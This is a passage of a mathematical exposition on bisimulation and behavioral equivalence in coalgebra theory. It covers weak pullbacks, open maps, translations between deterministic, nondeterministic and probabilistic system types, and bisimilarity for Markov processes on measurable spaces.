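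Bisimilarity for this functor is not transitive. The graph of a homomorphism is always a bisimulation, so 0 is bisimilar to ∗ and ∗ is bisimilar to 1, but 0 is not bisimilar to 1. Someone who used bisimilarity to transfer a goal from one model to the next in a sequence could get a different result by skipping a model.

### Weak pullbacks

The definitions coincide on sets if the functor satisfies a condition on pullbacks. The pullback of two functions f: A → C and g: B → C is the set Q of all pairs (a, b) with f(a) = g(b). F preserves weak pullbacks if, for all such f and g and all u in F(A) and v in F(B) with F(f)(u) = F(g)(v), there is some w in F(Q) with

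F(π₁)(w) = u and F(π₂)(w) = v.

The word "weak" means that w need not be unique. The tutorial *Categories and all that* (2014) describes uniqueness as too strong a requirement and the weak condition as "helpful and not too restrictive".

If F preserves weak pullbacks, every kernel bisimulation is an Aczel–Mendler bisimulation. Let f and g be homomorphisms from X and Y into a system (Z, γ), and let R be the set of pairs with f(x) = g(y). For any such pair,

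F(f)(α(x)) = γ(f(x)) = γ(g(y)) = F(g)(β(y)).

So α(x) and β(y) have the same image in F(Z). Since R is the pullback of f and g, the condition supplies a w in F(R) that projects to α(x) and β(y), which is a witness for (x, y). Choosing one for each pair gives ρ. ∎

The triple functor fails the condition when f and g are both the map from {0, 1} to {∗}, with u = (0, 0, 1) and v = (1, 0, 0).

Gumm also proves a converse, from joint work with Tobias Schröder. If the pairs with f(x) = g(y) form a bisimulation for all homomorphisms f and g into a common system, then F preserves weak pullbacks. Given any u and v with F(f)(u) = F(g)(v), the proof makes every state in A take the step u, every state in B the step v, and every state in C the step F(f)(u). Then f and g are homomorphisms, and the witness for any pair in Q is the w we need.

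An equivalent condition in Gumm's account is that composing two bisimulations always gives a bisimulation. The example with 0, ∗ and 1 fails this condition. *Coinductive reasoning for parametrized functors and monads* (2026) similarly states that relation lifting respects the composition of relations exactly when the functor preserves weak pullbacks.

Most commonly used functors have the property. Gumm lists constant functors, the identity, A × X, X^A and the powerset, and Staton adds discrete probability distributions. Composing functors that have the property preserves it, so the functors for automata, labeled transition systems, Markov chains with output and Markov decision processes have it too.

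For the powerset, we can take w to be all pairs in Q with a in u and b in v. For distributions, let p be the common image of u and v on C, and set

w(a, b) = u(a) · v(b) / p(f(a))

for each pair in Q with p(f(a)) > 0, and w(a, b) = 0 for the rest. Summing over b gives back u(a), and summing over a gives v(b). In the chain from the first section where a moves to b or c and b moves to a or c, each with probability 1/2, the formula gives the pairs (b, a) and (c, c) probability 1/2 each. This is the witness that a and b are bisimilar.

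The property can fail when transitions have weights that cancel. Suppose each transition has an integer weight, and merging states adds the weights of the transitions into them. State x outputs 0 and has a transition of weight 1 to p and one of weight −1 to q. States p and q output 1 and have no transitions. A second system has a single state y, which outputs 0 and has no transitions.

Merging p with q cancels the weights, so x and y are behaviorally equivalent. But a bisimulation containing (x, y) would also have to relate p to a state of the second system, and the only state there has a different output. *Identity-Preserving Lax Extensions and Where to Find Them* (2024) shows that if nonzero weights can add up to zero, there is no relation lifting for weighted transitions, standard or otherwise, that meets a few basic requirements, including sending equality to equality.

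### The case for behavioral equivalence

Many authors treat behavioral equivalence as the primary notion. It is transitive for every functor on sets. Suppose one pair of homomorphisms sends x and y to the same state of Z₁, and another sends y and z to the same state of Z₂. We can glue Z₁ and Z₂ together by merging the two images of each state in y's system. Gumm shows that the result is a system of the same type, and in it x and z have the same image. Behavioral equivalence also agrees with equality in the final coalgebra when one exists. Gumm found that almost all the relevant parts of the general theory hold without weak pullbacks.

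Another argument for using behavioral equivalence comes from modal logic. In a neighborhood model, each state has a collection of sets of states, called its neighborhoods, and a formula □φ is true at a state if the set of states where φ is true is one of that state's neighborhoods. The corresponding functor does not preserve weak pullbacks. Hansen, Kupke and Pacuit prove in *Neighbourhood Structures* (2009) that two states of finite neighborhood models satisfy the same formulas exactly when they are behaviorally equivalent. Bisimilarity is too strict, since states that satisfy the same formulas may not be bisimilar.

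Bisimulations are still useful for proofs. For every functor, checking pairs one step ahead establishes behavioral equivalence without constructing a third system. A witness also records how the moves match. For Markov chains, it is a joint distribution over pairs of next states. Similar liftings later give distances between states that behave almost alike.

Hansen and colleagues found it very difficult to describe behavioral equivalence by matching conditions of this kind, so they use precongruences (under the name "precocongruences") as a compromise. Within a single system, the largest precongruence is behavioral equivalence. Between two neighborhood models, it can still miss some equivalent pairs, but it comes closer than bisimilarity does. They also use bisimulations to prove Craig interpolation for this logic, which means that whenever one formula implies another, the first implies some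 formula in their shared vocabulary that in turn implies the second.

A precongruence is also easy to compute for finite systems. Staton describes a procedure that starts with all pairs of states and repeatedly deletes those that fail the condition for the relation formed by the remaining pairs. On Gumm's two-state system, the Hermida–Jacobs version deletes (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the first round, while the precongruence version deletes nothing. The precongruence version therefore seems the safer default for comparing models of an unfamiliar type.

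### Spaces and groups of states

When the states of a system form a space or a group, the maps between systems have to be continuous or respect addition. The map ρ has to meet the same condition, so choosing a witness for each pair is no longer enough to get an Aczel–Mendler bisimulation. Staton cites an example on Stone spaces, a kind of compact topological space that modal logicians use, where a Hermida–Jacobs bisimulation is not an Aczel–Mendler bisimulation. The probability measure functor on measurable spaces does not preserve weak pullbacks in general either, which matters for Markov processes with a continuum of states.

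*Aczel-Mendler Bisimulations in a Regular Category* (Dubut, 2023) points out that even the proof that two Aczel–Mendler bisimulations compose uses a form of the axiom of choice. Regular categories have a good theory of relations but need not satisfy that axiom. One that does not is the effective topos, a setting for computable functions, where a rule for picking witnesses would have to be computable. Dubut modifies the definition so that bisimulations compose without choice. The new definition agrees with the old one where choice is available, and with the other coalgebraic definitions under milder conditions than the old one needed.

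No such repair helps if a pair has no witness at all. Flynn-Connolly and colleagues give an example whose states, 0, e, t and e + t, form an abelian group in which adding any state to itself gives 0. Outputs are integers modulo 4. State e outputs 0 and moves to t, t outputs 2 and moves to 0, and 0 outputs 0 and stays at 0.

The functor is F(X) = ℤ/4 ⊕ (ℤ/2 ⊗ X), where ℤ/n is the group of integers modulo n. It keeps the full output but identifies two next states if they differ by a double, meaning z + z for some z in X. The only double in this system's group of states is 0, so no information about the next state is lost. In the final coalgebra, however, a behavior consists of the current output modulo 4 followed by only the parity of each later output. State e outputs 0, then 2, then 0 forever. Since 2 is even, e has the same image as the state 0, namely (0, 0, 0, …), so the two are behaviorally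 equivalent.

Suppose a bisimulation S contains the pair (e, 0). Adding any pair in S to itself gives (0, 0), so the step from (e, 0) also loses nothing and must lead to (t, 0). Then S contains (t, 0), which is a contradiction because t outputs 2 and 0 outputs 0. The definitions disagree because the final coalgebra contains states that the original system lacks. In the final coalgebra, t becomes (2, 0, 0, …), which counts as 0 when it is a next state because it is the double of (1, 0, 0, …).

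According to Flynn-Connolly and colleagues, the analogous functors on sets and vector spaces cannot behave like this. They also give two conditions that together make bisimilarity and behavioral equivalence coincide on a system in their setting. Let R be behavioral equivalence. The first condition is that F(R) contains a witness for every pair of outcomes that agree in the final coalgebra. The second is that one can choose the witnesses by a map that respects addition. The group Ext¹, a standard tool of algebra, measures the obstacle to such a choice. For vector spaces the obstacle is always zero, so only the existence of witnesses is in question.

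### Bisimulation from paths

In *Bisimulation from Open Maps*, Joyal, Nielsen and Winskel (1994) define bisimulation without choosing a functor for the type of system. They start from a category of models and a choice of which models count as paths. For labeled transition systems with an initial state, a path is a finite chain of moves, and a map between models must preserve the initial state and every labeled move. A map p: P → X from a path P represents one possible run of the system X.

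A map f: X → Y is open if it lets us lift extensions of runs. Suppose a run p in X becomes a run in Y under f, and this run extends to a longer run q there. Then p has to extend to a longer run p′ in X that f sends to q. In the diagram, m embeds the shorter path in the longer one, and p′ goes diagonally from Q to X:

```
   P  ---- p ---->  X
   |                |
   m                f
   |                |
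   v                v
   Q  ---- q ---->  Y
```

Gumm's systems with one and two q-states, redrawn with labeled moves, give an example of a map that is not open. In X, the label a leads to two states, one allowing only b and the other only c. The map merges these two states to give Y. It is not open because a run in X that performs a and reaches the state allowing only b cannot be extended by c, although its image in Y can.

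Two models are bisimilar in this account if a span of open maps connects them. Joyal and colleagues prove that for transition systems this definition agrees with Milner's bisimilarity. Given a bisimulation R, they make its pairs into a transition system whose moves are the matched moves, and the projections to the two original systems are open. Pulling back an open map gives another open map, so spans compose and bisimilarity is transitive in any category of models that has pullbacks.

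A different choice of paths gives a different equivalence. Suppose one machine performs a and b in either order but one at a time, and another performs them in parallel. If paths are chains of moves, the two machines are bisimilar. Joyal and colleagues also allow paths in which events are only partially ordered, so that neither a nor b has to come first. Only the parallel machine has such a run, so no span of open maps connects the two.

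The coalgebraic and path-based accounts are connected for nondeterministic systems. *Path category for free* (2018) starts from a coalgebraic type with nondeterministic branching and constructs a category of paths for which the open maps are exactly the coalgebra homomorphisms. Lasota had earlier gone in the other direction, from open maps to coalgebras. *Weighted and Branching Bisimilarities from Generalized Open Maps* (2023) generalizes the definition of open map to systems with weighted transitions.

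## Comparing deterministic, nondeterministic and probabilistic models

Two states are behaviorally equivalent if homomorphisms map them to the same state of some third system. Homomorphisms exist only between systems of the same type, so to compare models of different types, we first have to translate one into the type of the other, or both into a third type. For example, an agent that replaces a probabilistic model of a coin with a deterministic model of how the coin turns in the air would need such a translation to compare the two.

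### Natural transformations

Let F and G be two types of system. A natural transformation τ from F to G consists of a function τ_X: F(X) → G(X) for every set X, such that for every function f: X → Y

G(f) ∘ τ_X = τ_Y ∘ F(f).

This means that merging or renaming states gives the same result before translation as after it. The transformation turns every F-system (X, α) into a G-system with the same states and the step τ_X ∘ α. If f is a homomorphism from (X, α) to (Y, β), then

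G(f) ∘ τ_X ∘ α = τ_Y ∘ F(f) ∘ α = τ_Y ∘ β ∘ f,

so f is still a homomorphism after translation. It follows that τ preserves behavioral equivalence. If two homomorphisms send x and y to the same state of a third system, they still do so once we have translated all three systems.

The transformation reflects equivalence if states that are equivalent after translation were already equivalent before it. This holds whenever every τ_X is injective. Suppose that x in (X, α) and y in (Y, β) are equivalent after translation. Then there are a G-system (Z, γ) and homomorphisms f and g from the translated systems into it, with f(x) = g(y). We need to make Z into an F-system. Each state x′ of X gives a candidate for the step of f(x′), namely F(f)(α(x′)), and each state y′ of Y gives the candidate F(g)(β(y′)) for the step of g(y′). Translating the first candidate gives

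τ_Z(F(f)(α(x′))) = G(f)(τ_X(α(x′))) = γ(f(x′)),

and translating the second gives γ(g(y′)) in the same way. All the candidates for a state z therefore have the same image γ(z) under τ_Z. Since τ_Z is injective, they are the same element of F(Z), and we make this element the step of z. A state of Z with no candidate can take any step, for instance F(f)(α(x)). Now f and g are homomorphisms of type F, so x and y are equivalent as states of F-systems. ∎

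If both types have final coalgebras, τ also gives a function from behaviors of type F to behaviors of type G, so a goal defined on behaviors of type G applies to F-models too.

### Three translations of a coin-tossing device

A device has a button that tosses a coin and a display that shows the side facing up. Its set of outputs is O = {H, T}, and it has a state h that shows heads and a state t that shows tails. A deterministic model has type O × X, a probabilistic model O × D(X), and a nondeterministic model O × P(X). The translations below change only the part that describes the next state.

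Suppose first that the device turns the coin over each time instead of tossing it, with α(h) = (H, t) and α(t) = (T, h). To get a probabilistic model, we replace each next state with a point mass, the distribution that gives that state probability 1. This map from states to point masses is injective, and it is natural because D(f) sends the point mass at x to the point mass at f(x). Two deterministic devices are therefore equivalent exactly when their probabilistic versions are. The same embedding lets us connect a deterministic controller to a probabilistic environment.

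A deterministic device that computes its outputs from a hidden seed is not equivalent to a fair coin, however random the sequence looks. Given the device's current state, each possible next output has probability 0 or 1.

Now suppose the device really tosses the coin. A fair coin moves from either state to ½ h + ½ t, and a 90–10 coin moves from either state to 9/10 h + 1/10 t. To get a nondeterministic model, we replace each distribution with its support, the set of states that have positive probability. This replacement is also natural, because a merged state has positive probability exactly when at least one of the states merged into it does. But it is not injective, and it turns both coins into the same system, in which either state can move to h or t. As probabilistic systems, the coins are not equivalent, because homomorphisms preserve the probability that the next output is heads, which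 is 1/2 for one coin and 9/10 for the other. An agent can use the nondeterministic model to check whether tails can occur, but needs the probabilities to bet on it.

In the other direction there is no translation at all, even if we restrict it to nonempty finite sets of options. Suppose that u were a natural transformation from such sets to distributions, and apply it to the set {1, 2, 3}. Every permutation of the three options leaves the set unchanged, so by naturality it also leaves the distribution unchanged. The distribution must then be uniform, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). By the same argument, u assigns (1/2, 1/2) to a set {a, b}. Let f send 1 and 2 to a, and 3 to b. Merging first turns {1, 2, 3} into {a, b}, to which u assigns (1/2, 1/2). Translating first and then merging gives (2/3, 1/3). Naturality requires the two results to be equal, so u cannot exist. ∎

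Spreading probability evenly over the options can therefore make equivalent models of the device inequivalent. Suppose one nondeterministic model splits h into h₁ and h₂, according to whether the portrait on the coin is upright, which the display doesn't show. Any state can move to any of h₁, h₂ and t. This nondeterministic model is equivalent to the one with two states, but the even spread gives heads probability 2/3 in the larger model and 1/2 in the smaller.

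Merging equivalent states before spreading the probability evenly gives equivalent models the same probabilities, but these probabilities depend on the display. If the designers added a sensor for the portrait, h₁ and h₂ would no longer be equivalent, and the probability of heads would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 without any change to the coin.

Another solution is to keep more information by using multisets, which record how many times each element occurs. Merging elements adds their counts, and dividing each count by the total gives a natural map from nonempty finite multisets to distributions. Merging h₁ with h₂ now leaves two copies of heads and one of tails, so heads keeps its probability of 2/3. A set of possibilities doesn't contain these counts, so they have to come from another source.

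*Multiset bisimulations as a common framework for ordinary and probabilistic bisimulations* (De Frutos Escrig, Palomino and Fábregas, 2024) treats both ordinary and probabilistic systems as translations of multiset systems. Dropping the counts from the multisets gives an ordinary system. If each transition carries a probability, adding the probabilities of the transitions to each state gives a distribution. Neither map is injective. For example, a state with one transition to a dead end is bisimilar to a state with transitions to two dead ends in ordinary systems, but not in multiset systems.

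For translations whose components are surjective, de Frutos Escrig and colleagues show that the coarser bisimulations are exactly the relations that match steps at the finer level once we may exchange each step for any other with the same translation. The exchange may have to differ from one pair of related states to another. For example, a single state that returns to itself is bisimilar, as an ordinary system, to a tree in which each state at depth n has n + 1 successors. To match the tree as a multiset system, the loop would need a multiplicity of at least n + 1 for every n, but a multiset allows only finite multiplicities.

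### The hierarchy of probabilistic system types

Computer scientists have defined many types of system that combine probabilities with actions or with nondeterministic choice. *A hierarchy of probabilistic system types* (Sokolova, Bartels and de Vink, 2005) arranges them by expressiveness. An arrow from F to G in its diagram means that some mapping translates F-systems into G-systems so that states are bisimilar after the translation exactly when they were bisimilar before it. G is then at least as expressive as F. Some of the types are as follows, where 1 means that there may be no next state.

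| System | F(X) | What one step offers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial deterministic automaton | (1 + X)^A | for each action, at most one next state |
| Reactive system | (1 + D(X))^A | for each action, at most one distribution over next states |
| Generative system | 1 + D(A × X) | at most one distribution over pairs of an action and a next state |
| Simple Segala system | P(A × D(X)) | a choice of an action together with a distribution over next states |
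| Segala system | P(D(A × X)) | a choice of a distribution over pairs of an action and a next state |

A system of the first type becomes one of the second when we replace each successor state with the point mass on it. A reactive system becomes a simple Segala system when we list each available action with its distribution. A simple Segala system becomes a Segala system when we replace each pair (a, p) with the distribution that gives each (a, x) the probability p(x). All three maps are natural and injective, and so are their composites. Replacing each distribution with its support gives no arrow, because states that were not bisimilar can become bisimilar.

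For bisimilarity, an injective natural transformation is enough if F preserves weak pullbacks. The proof above shows that states that are bisimilar after translation are behaviorally equivalent as states of F-systems. Since F preserves weak pullbacks, they are then also bisimilar as states of F-systems.

This condition turned out to matter. In *A Formalized Hierarchy of Probabilistic System Types*, Hölzl, Lochbihler and Traytel checked the hierarchy with the proof assistant Isabelle. Their version has 14 types and 25 arrows and takes about 450 lines. They found an error concerning Vardi systems, which Sokolova confirmed. In a Vardi system, a step is either a set of moves or a distribution over moves, and a set with a single move counts as the same step as that move with probability 1.

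The following three states, whose moves all have the same label, show what goes wrong:

- x can move to either of two dead ends, with no probabilities given;
- y always moves to a single dead end;
- z moves to each of two dead ends with probability 1/2.

States x and y are bisimilar if we treat y's step as a set, and y and z are bisimilar if we treat it as a distribution. But x and z are not bisimilar, because a witness would have to project to a set of two moves on one side and a distribution over two moves on the other. So bisimilarity is not transitive for Vardi systems, although it is for Segala systems. This means no mapping from Vardi to Segala systems can both preserve and reflect bisimilarity, and Hölzl and colleagues removed the arrow for such a mapping and another arrow out of Vardi systems.

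The arrow to Segala systems is restored if we define the hierarchy by behavioral equivalence. The map sends a distribution p to {p}, and a set of moves to the set of point masses at those moves. These two rules agree on single moves, and the map is natural and injective, so by the proof above it preserves and reflects behavioral equivalence. The states x, y and z are all behaviorally equivalent, since merging the dead ends gives them the same step. This supports a remark in Sokolova's survey *Probabilistic systems coalgebraically* (2011) that behavioral equivalence may be more convenient than bisimilarity for probabilistic systems.

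### Different actions, sensors and time steps

Two models of the same broad type may still have different actions or outputs, and therefore different functors. To compare them, someone has to specify how the actions and outputs correspond, because the theory does not provide this correspondence.

For actions, the simplest case is a function r: B → A that specifies which action in A carries out each action in B. It gives a natural transformation from X^A to X^B that assigns to each b in B the next state under r(b). If an action in A is not in the image of r, the translation drops its transitions, and states that differ only under that action become equivalent.

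There may be no suitable function between the labels of two transition systems. *Relational Connectors and Heterogeneous Simulations* (Nora, Rot and colleagues, 2024) allows any relation between them. States x and y match if, for every related pair of labels l and m, each l-move from x has a matching m-move from y and vice versa. This two-way condition does not seem to come from a natural transformation, but it still respects behavioral equivalence on both sides, so one can replace either model with an equivalent one. If every label of the second system is related to some label of the first, then states of the second system are bisimilar whenever they match bisimilar states of the first. Otherwise, they could differ on a label that is unrelated to any label of the first system.

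The same framework also covers one-sided comparisons. In software testing, a specification may leave some inputs undefined, but an implementation has to accept every input. Nora and colleagues express conformance in the deterministic case as two requirements. After each input that the specification covers, the next states of the implementation and the specification must match. The specification must also permit every output that the implementation produces, and the next states must match after each of these outputs.

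For sensors, a function from one set of outputs to another gives a natural transformation, as when one thermometer shows degrees and the other shows only "warm" or "cold". If each sensor detects something that the other misses, both models have to go to a coarser set of outputs. In the worst case that set has one element, and then the fair coin and the 90–10 coin are equivalent again. *Coinductive reasoning for parametrized functors and monads* instead compares states relative to chosen relations on inputs and outputs. Relating more inputs makes equivalence harder to satisfy, since more pairs of inputs must lead to matching results, and relating more outputs makes it easier. (Noisy sensors need a comparison of probabilities, not just of outputs.)

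The states may also have to change, as with the device with a hidden seed. An observer who doesn't know the seed has a distribution over the device's states, and this distribution is not a state of the original model. *A Framework for Coalgebraic Reward-Sensitive Bisimulation* (Azevedo de Amorim, Kori and Muroya, 2026) gives the general construction. If H is a functor that builds the new states from the old ones, a natural transformation from H(F(X)) to G(H(X)) turns each F-system on X into a G-system on H(X), and H maps homomorphisms between F-systems to homomorphisms between the resulting G-systems.

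For the coin we can take H = D and let each new state show the probability of heads and move to the average next distribution. The device that turns its coin over, started from ½ h + ½ t, shows heads with probability 1/2 and moves to ½ t + ½ h, which is the same distribution. A fair coin started there does the same, so the translation makes the two equivalent, even though the first device never shows the same side twice in a row. The translation keeps the probability of each single output but loses the correlations between outputs. An agent that moves from a probabilistic model to a deterministic one can easily make the two models agree in this sense, so it would be a mistake to read much into their agreement.

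A natural transformation between the original types is not enough to relate models with different time steps, because it translates one step at a time. If one step of the slower model covers two of the faster one, we can compose the faster model's step with itself. A homomorphism that commutes with one step also commutes with two, so equivalent states stay equivalent. However, states that we could tell apart before can become equivalent. For example, if a device turns its coin over at each toss and we read the display only after every second toss, we always see the same side, just as we would if the coin had two heads or two tails. Recording both outputs of each double step preserves the distinction.

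When the number of steps varies, Sokolova, de Vink and Woracek, in *Coalgebraic Weak Bisimulation for Action-Type Systems*, first extend the system from single actions to finite words of actions. They then ignore silent steps, which an observer cannot see, and apply ordinary bisimilarity to the result. For transition systems, a move labeled a matches any sequence containing one a with any number of silent steps before and after it. Fully probabilistic systems are harder, because the probability of eventually performing a depends on runs of every length. *On path-based coalgebras and weak notions of bisimulation* (2017) points out that this requires a probability measure on the set of all complete runs. Discrete distributions are not enough, because that set can be uncountable even when the system has only two states.

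## A Markov process with a continuum of states

The distributions in D(X) give positive probability to at most countably many states, so they cannot describe a process that jumps to a uniformly random point of the interval [0, 1], since such a jump reaches each point with probability 0. Suppose one state jumps uniformly into the lower half of the interval and another uniformly into the upper half. Both reach every individual point with probability 0, so comparing successors one by one finds no difference, even if the process can continue only from the upper half. Adding the probabilities of equivalent successors, as Larsen and Skou do, doesn't help, because the sum of any number of zeros is zero. We have to compare the probabilities of whole sets of states.

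### Measurable spaces and the Giry monad

*Probability monads with submonads of deterministic states* (2022) explains that trying to assign a probability to every subset leads to foundational problems, so probability theory works with a chosen family of subsets. A σ-algebra on X is a family of subsets of X that contains X and is closed under complements and countable unions. A measurable space is a set with a σ-algebra, whose members are called measurable sets. On [0, 1] the usual choice is the Borel σ-algebra, the smallest one containing all intervals. A function f between measurable spaces is measurable if f⁻¹(B), the set of points that f sends into B, is measurable for every measurable B. Measurable spaces and measurable functions form a category, Meas, which replaces Set here.

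The Giry monad G sends a measurable space X to the space G(X) of all probability measures on X. The σ-algebra on G(X) is the smallest one that makes the function m ↦ m(A) measurable for every measurable subset A of X. For a measurable function f: X → Y, G(f) sends a measure m on X to the measure on Y that gives each measurable subset B the probability m(f⁻¹(B)).

A monad is a functor with two additional operations. For G, one operation sends each point to the point mass at that point, and the other averages a probability measure on G(X) into a single measure on X. Averaging lets us combine two random steps. If k(x, ·) is the distribution after one step from x, and h(y, ·) is the distribution after a further step from y, then the probability of being in A after both steps is ∫ h(y, A) k(x, dy).

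A labeled Markov process has a measurable space S of states and a countable set of actions. For each action a it has a Markov kernel τ_a, a function of a state and a measurable set with two properties:

- for each state x, τ_a(x, ·) is a measure on S with total at most 1;
- for each measurable set A, τ_a(x, A) is a measurable function of x.

Here τ_a(x, A) is the probability that a takes x into A, and any missing probability is the chance that the process halts. If we add a point for halting, the two properties together state that x ↦ τ_a(x, ·) is a measurable function from S to G(1 + S). With one such function for each action, a labeled Markov process is a coalgebra on Meas. A homomorphism is a measurable function f with

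τ_a(x, f⁻¹(B)) = τ′_a(f(x), B)

for every state x, action a and measurable set B.

### Reducing [0, 1] to two states

Let |A| be the length of a Borel set A, so that |[0, 1]| = 1. The process has the single action a and the kernel

τ(x, A) = |A|/2 if x < 1/2, and τ(x, A) = |A| if x ≥ 1/2.

A state below 1/2 halts with probability 1/2 and otherwise jumps to a uniformly random point. A state at or above 1/2 always jumps.

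The set [0, 1/2) generates a σ-algebra Λ with four members: ∅, [0, 1/2), [1/2, 1] and [0, 1]. A σ-algebra is stable, or closed under the dynamics, if for every A in it, every action a and every rational number r, it also contains the set of states x with τ_a(x, A) > r. The probabilities for Λ are as follows.

| A | τ(x, A) for x < 1/2 | τ(x, A) for x ≥ 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
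| [1/2, 1] | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| [0, 1] | 1/2 | 1 |

The set of states with τ(x, A) > r is [0, 1], [1/2, 1] or empty, depending on r. All three sets are in Λ, so Λ is stable. If we cut the interval at 1/3 instead, the jump into [0, 1/3) has probability 1/6 from states below 1/2 and probability 1/3 from the other states. The states where this probability exceeds 1/4 form the set [1/2, 1], which is not in the σ-algebra generated by the cut at 1/3, so that σ-algebra is not stable.

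Since the probabilities in the table depend only on which half x is in, we can merge each half into one state. The state "low" moves to "low" and "high" with probability 1/4 each and halts with probability 1/2. The state "high" moves to each with probability 1/2. The map from [0, 1] to these two states is a homomorphism, so the small model gives the same probabilities as the large one. For example, the process can perform *a* at least *n* times with probability (3/4)ⁿ⁻¹ from any state in the upper half, and with half that probability from any state in the lower half.

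### State bisimulation and event bisimulation

Desharnais, Edalat and Panangaden studied a definition of bisimulation that starts from a relation R between states. A set C is R-closed if, for every related pair, it contains both states or neither. R is a state bisimulation if, whenever x R y,

τ_a(x, C) = τ_a(y, C)

for every action a and every measurable R-closed set C. For an equivalence relation on a finite process, this is Larsen and Skou's condition. In the example, "in the same half" is a state bisimulation, and its closed sets are the members of Λ.

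*Bisimulation and cocongruence for probabilistic systems* (Danos, Desharnais and colleagues, 2006) instead defines bisimulation using measurable sets. An event bisimulation is a stable σ-algebra of measurable sets, and it relates two states if no set in it contains exactly one of them. *A classification of bisimilarities for general Markov decision processes* (Moroni and Sánchez Terraf, 2024) proves that states of two processes are event bisimilar in the disjoint union exactly when homomorphisms send them to the same state of a third process. Event bisimilarity is therefore behavioral equivalence in Meas.

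Event bisimulation also has a simple logic, whose formulas are ⊤, which is true everywhere, conjunctions φ ∧ ψ, and ⟨a⟩_{>q} φ, which is true at x if action a leads from x to a state satisfying φ with probability greater than the rational number q. In the example, ⟨a⟩_{>1/2} ⊤ is true exactly on the upper half. Danos and colleagues prove that the sets these formulas define generate the smallest stable σ-algebra, so two states are event bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas.

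State-bisimilar states always satisfy the same formulas. The converse holds if the state space is analytic, meaning that it is a continuous image of a Polish space. A Polish space, such as [0, 1] or Rⁿ, has a countable dense subset and a complete metric. To prove the converse, let R relate states that satisfy the same formulas.

1. If x R y, then τ_a(x, ·) and τ_a(y, ·) agree on every set that a formula defines, since otherwise some q would lie between the two values.
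2. These sets are closed under intersection, so by a standard theorem the two measures also agree on the σ-algebra that the sets generate.
3. There are only countably many formulas. On an analytic space, the unique structure theorem then implies that this σ-algebra contains every measurable R-closed set.

So R is a state bisimulation. ∎

### Composing spans

In *Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (1997), Blute, Desharnais and colleagues extended Larsen and Skou's notion of bisimulation to Polish spaces. It turned out to be "a rather hard mathematical result" that the extended notion gives an equivalence relation. When bisimulations are spans, the difficulty is proving transitivity. Suppose a span S ← T → S′ relates x to y, and a span S′ ← T′ → S″ relates y to z. To relate x to z, we need a process W with homomorphisms to T and T′ whose composites to S′ are equal. Such a W is called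 a semi-pullback of T → S′ ← T′. Unlike a pullback, it need not be unique in any sense.

For discrete distributions, the formula u(a) · v(b) / p(f(a)) gives the probability of the pair (a, b) when we choose a common image according to p and then pick a and b independently among the states with that image. On a continuum, each image may have probability 0, and the formula then divides by zero. We instead need conditional probabilities given an event of probability 0. Abbas Edalat showed that suitable ones exist for analytic spaces and used them to construct semi-pullbacks.

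In *Semipullbacks of labelled Markov processes* (2017), Pachl and Sánchez Terraf avoid conditional probabilities. They first find a joint measure on pairs of states that has the right marginals but may be only finitely additive. They then approximate sets from inside by compact sets to show that the measure is countably additive. Their construction works for every universally measurable subset of a Polish space, meaning a subset that, for each finite Borel measure, differs from some Borel set only by a set of measure zero. These subsets include all analytic sets and their complements.

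Cospans need no joint distribution. We compose two of them by gluing their third systems together, as on sets. Moroni and Sánchez Terraf note that this gluing is possible in Meas for all labeled Markov processes, so behavioral equivalence is transitive on any state space. On the spaces that Pachl and Sánchez Terraf cover, spans, cospans and Aczel–Mendler bisimulations all relate the same states.

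### A set that no experiment can detect

On general measurable spaces, state and event bisimilarity can differ. Sánchez Terraf (2010), in *Unprovability of the Logical Characterization of Bisimulation*, starts with a subset V of (0, 1) to which the uniform distribution assigns no probability. The axiom of choice guarantees that such sets exist. By a theorem of Łoś and Marczewski, there are two measures, m₀ and m₁, that agree with the uniform distribution on all Borel sets but give V different probabilities. The states are the points of (0, 1) and three more, s, t and x, and V counts as measurable. The process works as follows:

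- the action ∞ takes s into (0, 1) according to m₀, and takes t there according to m₁;
- for each open interval B with rational endpoints there is an action that takes every point of B to x and that no other state can perform;
- x cannot perform any action.

The states s and t are event bisimilar. The Borel sets of (0, 1) together with {s, t} and {x} generate a stable σ-algebra, and m₀ and m₁ agree on it.

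But s and t are not state bisimilar. For any two points of (0, 1), some interval B contains only one of them, and only that point can perform B's action. So no state bisimulation can relate two different points of (0, 1), or relate a point of (0, 1) to s, t or x. This makes V closed under every state bisimulation, and s and t have different probabilities of moving into V under ∞.

An observer who presses buttons and records frequencies can't tell s from t, since no formula of the logic separates them. Event bisimilarity therefore seems the better account of observable behavior. State bisimilarity depends on a set that matters only because the model includes it among its measurable sets.

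The example also shows that spans don't compose in general. Deleting t from the process gives one model, and deleting s gives another. Both have homomorphisms to a third model, which has only Borel sets on the interval and a single starting state that jumps uniformly. So s and t are each bisimilar to that starting state, but not to each other. The two homomorphisms have no semi-pullback, because the states lying over V would need two different probabilities in a semi-pullback. Whether s and t are state bisimilar depends on which other models we consider. They are not state bisimilar in the disjoint union of the first two models, but they become so if we add the third.

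The states in this example can be points of the real line, so the state space need not be enormous. Sánchez Terraf also shows that the standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that the logic characterizes state bisimilarity on some spaces only slightly more complicated than analytic ones. Pachl and Sánchez Terraf give another process without semi-pullbacks, in which V is the interval [0, 1/2]. Semi-pullbacks fail to exist there because the σ-algebra is too small, containing only the countable sets and their complements.

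World models avoid these problems if their states are lists of real numbers and their measurable sets are the Borel sets. Luckhardt and colleagues likewise use analytic spaces for their Markov decision processes. Changing the σ-algebra can still affect goals. The identity map from Sánchez Terraf's process to the same process with a smaller σ-algebra that omits V is a homomorphism that merges no states. But a utility function that rewards being in V has no expected value in the new model, because V is no longer measurable.

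Nondeterministic choice limits the logical approach more severely. *The complexity of bisimilarity on pointmass processes* (2026) considers countably branching trees in which every path ends. No countable logic whose formulas define measurable sets can characterize bisimilarity for these trees, even when their depth is only slightly beyond the finite levels.

### Final coalgebras from formulas

Repeatedly applying the functor to a one-element set is less reliable in Meas than in Set. Ignacio Viglizzo's dissertation, *Coalgebras on Measurable Spaces*, shows that the probability functor does not preserve the limits of such sequences. A consistent choice of probabilities at every finite stage need not come from a measure on the limit.

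Final coalgebras still exist for many types of system, including G(1 + X), the type of our process on [0, 1]. Moss and Viglizzo build them from a modal language in *Harsanyi Type Spaces and Final Coalgebras Constructed from Satisfied Theories* (2005). The theory of a state is the set of all formulas true at it, and the final coalgebra consists of the theories of all states of all systems of the type. The map from our process to the final coalgebra sends the states in [0, 1] to two theories, one for each half of the interval.

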